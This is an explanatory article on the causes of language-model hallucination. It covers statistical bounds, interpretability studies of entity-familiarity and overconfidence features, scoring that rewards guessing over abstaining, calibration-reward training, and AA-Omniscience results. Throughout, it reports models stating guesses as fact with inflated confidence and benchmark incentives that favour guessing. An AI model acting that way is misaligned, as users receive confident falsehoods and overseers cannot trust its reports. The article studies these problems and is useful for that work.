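Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough either. A pretrained model learns how often people write those words about a subject, which may not match the gaps in its own knowledge. The theorem's bound still holds when the training text includes abstentions.

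Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model writes a statement that was not in its training text. If the training text is entirely true, every hallucination is a new statement. Under the regularity assumption, almost every unseen statement is false, so a new statement is almost always a hallucination. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it keeps the model from writing anything new.

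Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training text grew unless one of their assumptions held, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't weaken in this way, so more data won't end hallucination while the model keeps innovating. However, both papers count a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so a true statement that nobody would ever write counts as a hallucination.

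The regularity assumption is a poor fit for subjects with some structure. A chemist, for example, can see that some untested compounds are more promising than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replaced the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that writes such statements can expect to make one discovery for every false statement.

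They tested this by training two families of models on data about materials and gene regulation, with different singleton rates. The models had to reproduce results from after their training cutoffs, and those trained on more singletons made more correct discoveries. So going beyond the training text has benefits as well as drawbacks when the facts have an underlying structure. The original argument still holds for facts without such structure, such as a stranger's birthday.

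### Testing the theory on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted link by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They drew the number of repetitions from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and many appear rarely. They set the singleton rate by changing the distribution's shape.

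Their first models were bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. The facts were film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can easily give a film another film's year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

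The share of false records was only about half the singleton rate. This is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, transformer models that are older and far smaller than today's chatbots. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, in this case 10,000 invented biographies giving each person's name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained at lower rates produced fewer false biographies and learned faster.

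Miao and Kearns also tried making calibration worse on purpose. Using data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for most of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. False statements in its free writing fell by roughly 40%. They suggest that repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well, so it produces doubtful ones less often. This fits Das and Srivastava's result, since such a model would write fewer new statements.

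The size and timing of the effect varied with the type of model. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help any of the four models.

The 40% reduction also applies only to biographies that the model wrote without a prompt. When Miao and Kearns gave it a name and asked it to complete the birthday, its error rate stayed about the same after the intervention, but kept falling slowly in the ordinary run. Someone who asks a chatbot for a particular date is also prompting it for a specific fact, so repetition may help them much less.

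The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination under controlled conditions. They don't show how much of a commercial chatbot's error rate singletons explain, because nobody outside the company can count the facts in its training text. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication, so the test wasn't fully independent.

### How often a model must see a fact

The theorem's best case is a model that has memorized all of its training text. Real models memorize only part of it, so they also make mistakes about facts that it contained.

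*Facts in Stats* (2025) credits Kandpal and colleagues, among others, with showing in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in pretraining. PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, became a common test of this. *Facts in Stats* also describes a 2024 experiment that inserted fictional facts into pretraining and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter with a fact raised its probability a little, but the gain faded unless the fact came up again.

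*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo, a language model with several saved versions from different stages of training. The probability of a correct answer rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of times the fact appeared in the training data, so going from 10 appearances to 100 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This pattern emerged early in training and strengthened over time.

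Counting how often a fact appears in the training data gives only a rough measure of what a model has learned. For *LMEnt* (2025), researchers trained a model with a billion parameters and tested it on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They counted the passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The model recalled frequent facts better, but it also forgot some facts between tests. A passage can mention both a person and a city without stating that the person was born there, so the count doesn't exactly match the number of times the model read the fact.

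These results don't give a fixed number of appearances after which a model knows a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) trained several kinds of model on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Because a model may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later, the study stopped looking for a single moment of learning and instead treated recall as changing gradually with the number of times a model encounters a fact.

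A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about a fact while still assigning a high probability to the sentence that stated it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on one fact after another. In 54 cases where training had only repeated the same statements, the model later failed every test question about the fact, yet the sentence stating the fact had typically kept 69% of the probability it had gained. Pretraining may work differently from fine-tuning, but this result suggests that a model's familiarity with a sentence is weak evidence that it can use the fact in it.

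### References, dates and thinly reported events

Kalai and Vempala's argument applies separately to each kind of fact, so the same model can have a minimum error rate close to zero for capital cities and a high one for people's lunches. If half of the training posts about lunches appeared only once, about half of what a calibrated model wrote about lunches would be false.

The theory fits obscure dates best. A model can't infer one stranger's birthday from another's, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong. Many other dates are partly predictable. If a model has learned that a politician held office in the 1850s, it can rule out most birth years, so its guess will be closer, though probably still wrong.

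References fit this explanation less well, as Kalai and Vempala point out. Authors and institutions want people to find their publications, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on CVs, university pages and several indexes. Few references other than very recent ones should therefore be singletons, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides references in its parameters. They also suggest letting the model consult a database while it writes, even one built entirely from its training text.

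The studies of recall likely explain errors in references. A paper on hearing loss among church organists may appear in the training text five or ten times, so it isn't a singleton, but that may be too few for reliable recall. Text that connects the paper to the claim a user wants to support may be much rarer than the title.

Whether an event is a singleton in the training text depends largely on how many people wrote about it. Many outlets report a national election within minutes, but a vote in a small town may appear in only one local newspaper. The training text also contains less about events shortly before the cutoff, because it doesn't include articles, summaries and encyclopedia entries written about them after that date.

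The singleton rate can't estimate errors about events after the cutoff. Good and Turing's method assumes that new questions come from the same source as the old text, and Kalai and Vempala assume a world that doesn't change. Even if a model had memorized every news report up to its cutoff, and no fact in them was a singleton, its training text would contain nothing about the following week.

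## Why a guess is stated as fact

Gaps in the training data explain why a model gets an obscure fact wrong, but not why it answers at all. Chatbots sometimes say they don't know instead, and whether they do depends partly on how the network processes unfamiliar names and partly on what developers reward during training.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

As a network processes a prompt, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to something a person can name, such as "sport" or "apology". Researchers call these directions features and find them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each list into a few components drawn from a very large set.

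In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

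Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features worked for all four kinds of name. For example, one responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' cutoff.

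The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by altering them while the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every question, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

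Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which has had no post-training, so post-training seems to have linked refusals to an existing familiarity signal. The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, normally copy facts from the name to the place where the answer begins. When the unknown-name feature is active, they attend less to the name.

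### How a familiar name switches off the refusal

In March 2025, Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on its interpretability research website, Transformer Circuits Thread. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, Haiku wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

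The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Any chat prompt activates these features, so the model declines by default, and an unfamiliar name activates them more strongly. A question about Michael Jordan activates other features, for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model writes "Basketball".

Anthropic's researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they boosted the known-answer features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

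The weakness of this arrangement is that a model can recognise a name without having the fact that the user wants. When asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". It is a famous paper, but Karpathy didn't write it. The researchers' analysis suggests that the error happened in three steps:

1. Karpathy's name activated several of the known-name and known-answer features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did.
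2. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, so Haiku didn't decline.
3. Haiku then had to produce a title. It had no reliable link between Karpathy and a particular paper, so it predicted a plausible one from the fact that Karpathy works on deep learning.

Haiku declined to name a paper when the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to invent a paper for an author it partly recognises than for one it does not recognise at all. Requests for references often combine a familiar subject or author with a missing title.

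The Karpathy reply is one example from an old model, and the mechanism is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question didn't make Haiku decline. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments can't show how common the misfire is, because they discarded the partly known names, which are the most likely to cause it.

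### Where inflated confidence comes from

A model that answers when it should abstain often fails to give its answer a low confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using two small open chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Whenever the model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one and asked for its confidence again.

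Zhao and colleagues used the scores that determine a model's next token to measure how strongly it favoured high figures. They subtracted the average score of six low figures, between 0 and 30, from the average score of six high ones, between 70 and 99. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated confidence, at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

They then focused on wrong answers where the edit sharply reduced confidence, and traced which connections in the network had produced the original high confidence. In each model, removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the difference between the high and low scores. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and were largely the same across all three question sets.

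A control experiment on Qwen tested whether these components respond to the truth. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the right answer, "politician", with another wrong occupation, "priest", and with an unrelated phrase, "board game". Across the questions tested, the internal measure fell by 8.5 on average after a right answer, 7.7 after a plausible wrong one and 8.7 after an unrelated one. The components therefore seem to favour the answer the model originally gave, whether or not it is right.

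Other parts of the network do appear to respond to whether an answer is correct. For some questions, the right answer raised the model's confidence, and none of the ten components most important in those cases were among the ten behind the inflated figures.

Weakening the ten components behind the inflated figures improved calibration. On PopQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 49 to 11 points for Qwen and from 57 to 2 points for Llama. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it fell from 28 to 19 points for Qwen and from 17 to 7 for Llama. But lowering all of a model's confidence figures can also reduce ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. Platt scaling, a standard statistical correction applied to the stated figures, produced a lower ECE than weakening the components did in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues ran. The experiment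 is therefore more useful for explaining inflated confidence than for correcting it.

### A model's own answers and a user's

The chat format also raises a model's confidence. Labels in the conversation separate the user's messages from the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 questions from MMLU, each with a possible answer placed in either the user's message or the model's reply, and measured the model's confidence in that answer. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

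| How confidence was measured | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | +15.8 | +9.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +17.9 | +11.2 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +26.1 | +22.2 |

The size of the effect varied widely. On stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen3.

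The researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options for every question. Only one option can be right, so the four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it.

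Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own reply as one it must have had good reason to give. But the models hadn't chosen most of these answers, since the researchers placed every option in the reply in turn. The effect seems to depend on where the answer appears in the conversation, not on whether the model came up with it. It also appeared on questions without options, where it averaged between 7.5 and 19.6 points depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

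If a user asks "How sure are you?" right after a model answers, the confidence figure it gives is therefore likely to be too high. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's own before asking for a confidence figure, which requires no retraining.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

Developers judge their models largely by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

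p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. A model that guessed 1,000 birthdays would score about three points on average and make about 997 false statements. It could avoid all of those false statements by abstaining every time, but it would then score 0.

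Nine of the ten widely used tests examined in OpenAI's 2025 preprint mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

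Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the benchmark's questions and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores influence models indirectly, because developers choose training data, designs and methods that raise the scores. This is plausible, but their count of tests doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing comes from those choices.

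### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

A test can discourage guessing by taking away points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If the test's designers want models to answer only when they are more than t likely to be right, they can set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for L:

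L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it is worth giving. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 points for a 90% threshold.

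An invented example shows how the penalty can change a ranking. Two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The cautious model abstains on the other 40, while the guesser answers all 40 and gets 10 right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Examiners have long used such penalties, and some hallucination tests use them too. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, and adding it to the well-known tests that developers already compete on. The same model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, which it can't do if the penalty is hidden. GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini under open rubrics.

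Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced right ones, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. Open rubrics gave developers a reason to adopt it. The method takes more computation than answering each question once.

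### What post-training does to calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training worsened calibration in all six open models they tested, as it had in GPT-4. They used MMLU to compare each model before and after post-training. They also tested the post-trained versions with and without the usual chat labels, to check whether the labels caused the worse calibration.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
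|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| After post-training, without chat labels | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| After post-training, with chat labels | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Post-training caused most of the loss in calibration. The loss was largest in the smallest Gemma 3 model, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6 to 42 points even though its accuracy improved. Asking the models to state their confidence produced the same overall pattern.

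These models went through several kinds of post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which kind is responsible. Human ratings are one likely cause. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human raters and score the chatbot's replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident replies, whether or not they are right. They also cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who blame preference collapse, in which training for the most popular reply leads the model to neglect alternatives that may be correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that human raters also prefer replies that agree with them.

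However, the 2025 preprint cites studies in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model can make fewer errors after such training and still be more overconfident about the ones that remain.

If an automatic grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model earns the same reward for an answer whether it says it is 99% sure or 20% sure. This reward doesn't discourage inflated confidence, and abstaining never earns anything.

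Teaching a model new facts during post-training can also make it hallucinate more. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know. Once a model has learned the new facts, it may hallucinate more about the old ones.

### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

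Developers can instead make the reward depend on the model's stated confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to reason through a question, answer it and state a confidence p. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q × (2p − p²) + (1 − q) × (−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

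The last term is zero only when p equals q, so the model scores best by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, stating 40% scores 0.16 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.09. The q² term also rewards being right more often, so the model can't score well by answering badly and stating low confidence.

After this training, ECE fell from 38 to 5 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of the model's errors with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers also widened, so training did more than lower its confidence overall.

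*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes confident errors partly to training models on each answer separately, and argues for training them on the consistency of related answers. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that scoring each answer separately can still calibrate models well if the reward takes confidence into account.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning when it was uncertain. The rewards were as follows.

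| | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

With these rewards, adding a marker gives a higher expected reward when 3.5p is greater than 5p − 2(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. This holds when p is below about 57%. Training raised the share of wrong answers that carried a marker from 38% to 59% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may come from formatting, because only 59% of replies ended with an answer in the required form before training and nearly all did afterwards.

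Both kinds of training require questions with known answers, and the first also made the model less confident in some right answers. On Natural Questions, one of the test sets, the model still had moderate confidence in some wrong answers. In a system that used the marker to help decide when to search for documents, 88% of the trained model's wrong answers triggered a search, compared with 15% before training. About 17% of the answers that triggered a search after training were already right, so those searches were unnecessary.

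### Poor grading or missing self-knowledge

OpenAI's argument that models can avoid hallucination by abstaining assumes that a model has some usable sign of its own uncertainty, which critics dispute.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, has no internal sign of when it doesn't know something. It only continues patterns in text, and a low token probability means only that a phrase has little precedent. They say better grading might train it to write "I don't know" more often, but it would still have no basis for deciding when. They conclude that only an outside system can prevent hallucination. Their system, the Licensing Oracle, checks each claim against a structured set of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. In their experiments, it blocked every false answer.

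An outside check of this kind can work very well, but that doesn't show that the model lacks useful signals of its own. The check also needs the relevant facts, which are hardest to find for the obscure details that models tend to get wrong.

The experiments on models' internal features count against the stronger part of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument. Gemma 2 had features that separated names it could answer questions about from names it couldn't, and changing those features changed whether it declined to answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Guo and colleagues found that their training sharpened a confidence signal already in the pretrained model, and that expected calibration error (ECE) fell sharply without any outside check on the answers.

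But these signals are imperfect. The Karpathy error suggests that Haiku's signal responded more to the name than to the specific fact, and the components that Zhao and colleagues found depended little on whether the answer was right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that some errors arise because a model fails to retrieve or apply a fact it has learned. A fix aimed only at missing facts wouldn't address those errors.

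Xu and colleagues (2024) proved mathematically that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, a result also described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. This seems to contradict OpenAI more directly, but the proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one as a hallucination. Under that definition, "I don't know" can also be a hallucination when the question has an answer, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that abstains instead of stating falsehoods.

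Nobody has yet measured how much of the problem comes from grading and how much from poor self-knowledge. That would require training copies of one model that differ only in how the grader treats errors and abstentions. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that both matter. Changing the reward greatly reduced confident errors, but 41% of the wrong answers were still unmarked even when the reward penalised unmarked errors.

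## Names, dates, figures and other specific facts

Errors on specific facts are easiest to count when every question has one short answer that a grader can check, such as a name, a date or a number. OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, SimpleQA, in 2024. Its questions were hard for the models of the time, and GPT-4o got 38% right. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions from which they had removed duplicates and wrong reference answers. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was getting 72% of that set right. The sets differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the best models were clearly getting better at short general questions.

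AA-Omniscience, a newer test, covers more specialised knowledge and also measures how often a model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

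### Writing the questions

A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation, and then filtered and revised them. The program drafted a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Because many cases have done so, it narrowed the question to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, an appeal court based in Britain. It dropped another question, about a copper mine's output, as too ambiguous to repair.

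Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard. Error rates on AA-Omniscience are therefore much higher than they would be on the questions people usually ask. Little of the difficulty comes from recent events, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concerned information first published in 2025.

The models get no documents or web search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and says that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

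### Grading the answers

A second AI model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question requires the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partly correct |
| "28.0" | Incorrect |
| A statement that the model isn't certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

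A guess that follows an admission of ignorance also counts as not attempted. In the grading guide's example, a model answers that it doesn't know who proposed a famous thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers. One is correct, but the model gets neither credit nor a penalty.

Three scores follow from the grades. Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partly correct ones, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions:

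accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were wrong. On the rest, it abstained or was partly correct.

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, both in per cent, then

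net score = A − H × (100 − A) / 100

so any two of the three scores give the third, apart from rounding.

### The first results

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and hallucination rate.

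In this table, the last two columns follow from the published scores and ignore partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 41% | 43% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

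Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. It abstained often and also answered far fewer questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained when it lacked the answer, but it had the highest net score because it answered far more questions correctly than the other models.

Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a higher net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. This fits the distinction between storing facts, which extra parameters help with, and recognising that one is missing, which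 seems to depend more on training.

### The October 2026 revision

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, which developers could have used in training. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell because the easy questions were gone, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

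The revision barely changed the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was 51% on the old version and 50% on the new one. But the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15% to 4%, and its wrong answers fell from about 7.5% of all questions to about 2%. Its accuracy fell only from 50% to 48%.

Corrected questions may explain part of that fall. If a model makes very few errors, a few faulty reference answers can account for many of its apparent errors. Such faults are common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a review of nine other benchmarks that found invalid questions in all of them. Artificial Analysis also changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have affected the result.

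### A high score with frequent guessing

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest reasoning setting. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly.

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to give the right answer to 100 − 79 = 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

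On 1,000 questions, that is about 790 right answers, 120 wrong answers, and 90 partly correct answers or abstentions. Leaving out those 90, about 13% of the model's answers are wrong (120 out of 910). But when the model doesn't have the right answer, it is somewhat more likely to give a wrong one than to abstain.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise even if it makes no more errors. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 28. Its hallucination rate is 12 / 40, or 30%. A later version makes the same 12 errors but correctly answers 19 of the 28 questions the first version abstained on. It abstains on only 9, so its hallucination rate is 12 / 21, or 57%. Users are better off with the later version, although its hallucination rate is nearly twice as high.

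This also means that two models' rates are measured on different questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers the 21% of questions it missed, many of them presumably very obscure, while Argon's covers the 52% that Argon missed, and Fable 5.2 may know the answers to many of those.

More reasoning did little to reduce Fable 5.2's guessing. With reasoning set two levels below the maximum, the model had an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64, which also gives a hallucination rate of about 57%.

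### What the low-guessing models give up

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon with high reasoning have the lowest hallucination rates on version 1.1, at about 4% each. Argon's accuracy is 48%, 31 points below that of Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon with high reasoning has an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%.

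The table adds Claude Opus 5.5, whose accuracy follows from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate of 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

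Argon left about half of the questions without a full answer, but only about one in 24 of the answers it gave was wrong. Fable 5.2 answered far more questions, and about one in eight of its answers was wrong. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but a pharmacist or a lawyer might reasonably set a higher penalty. This table shows roughly how three of the models would score with other penalties, assuming they gave the same answers.

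| Points lost for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2 (max) | Carbon (high) | Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | 16 | 29 |

With a penalty of 3 points, the models score almost the same, and with a penalty of 9, the model with the least knowledge ranks first. This assumes that the penalty doesn't change how the models answer, but a model told that the penalty was 9 points might abstain more often.

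The older version of the test had already shown that net score alone can hide large differences between models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported net scores of 42 for Argon and 43 for GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was 13 points more accurate and its hallucination rate was more than three times as high.

Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination separately in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have some reason to train models to abstain, which they wouldn't have if answers were marked only right or wrong.

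### Whether the wrong answers show overconfidence

The results measure errors and abstentions, not stated confidence. Artificial Analysis doesn't ask the models how likely they are to be right, and it tells them to give only the answer, so their responses contain little wording that could show confidence or doubt.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still be perfectly calibrated. Fable 5.2 had a hallucination rate of 57%, but it was right about 87% of the time when it answered. If its average confidence in those answers was also 87%, it wasn't overconfident about them. It would have been answering when it was fairly sure but not certain.

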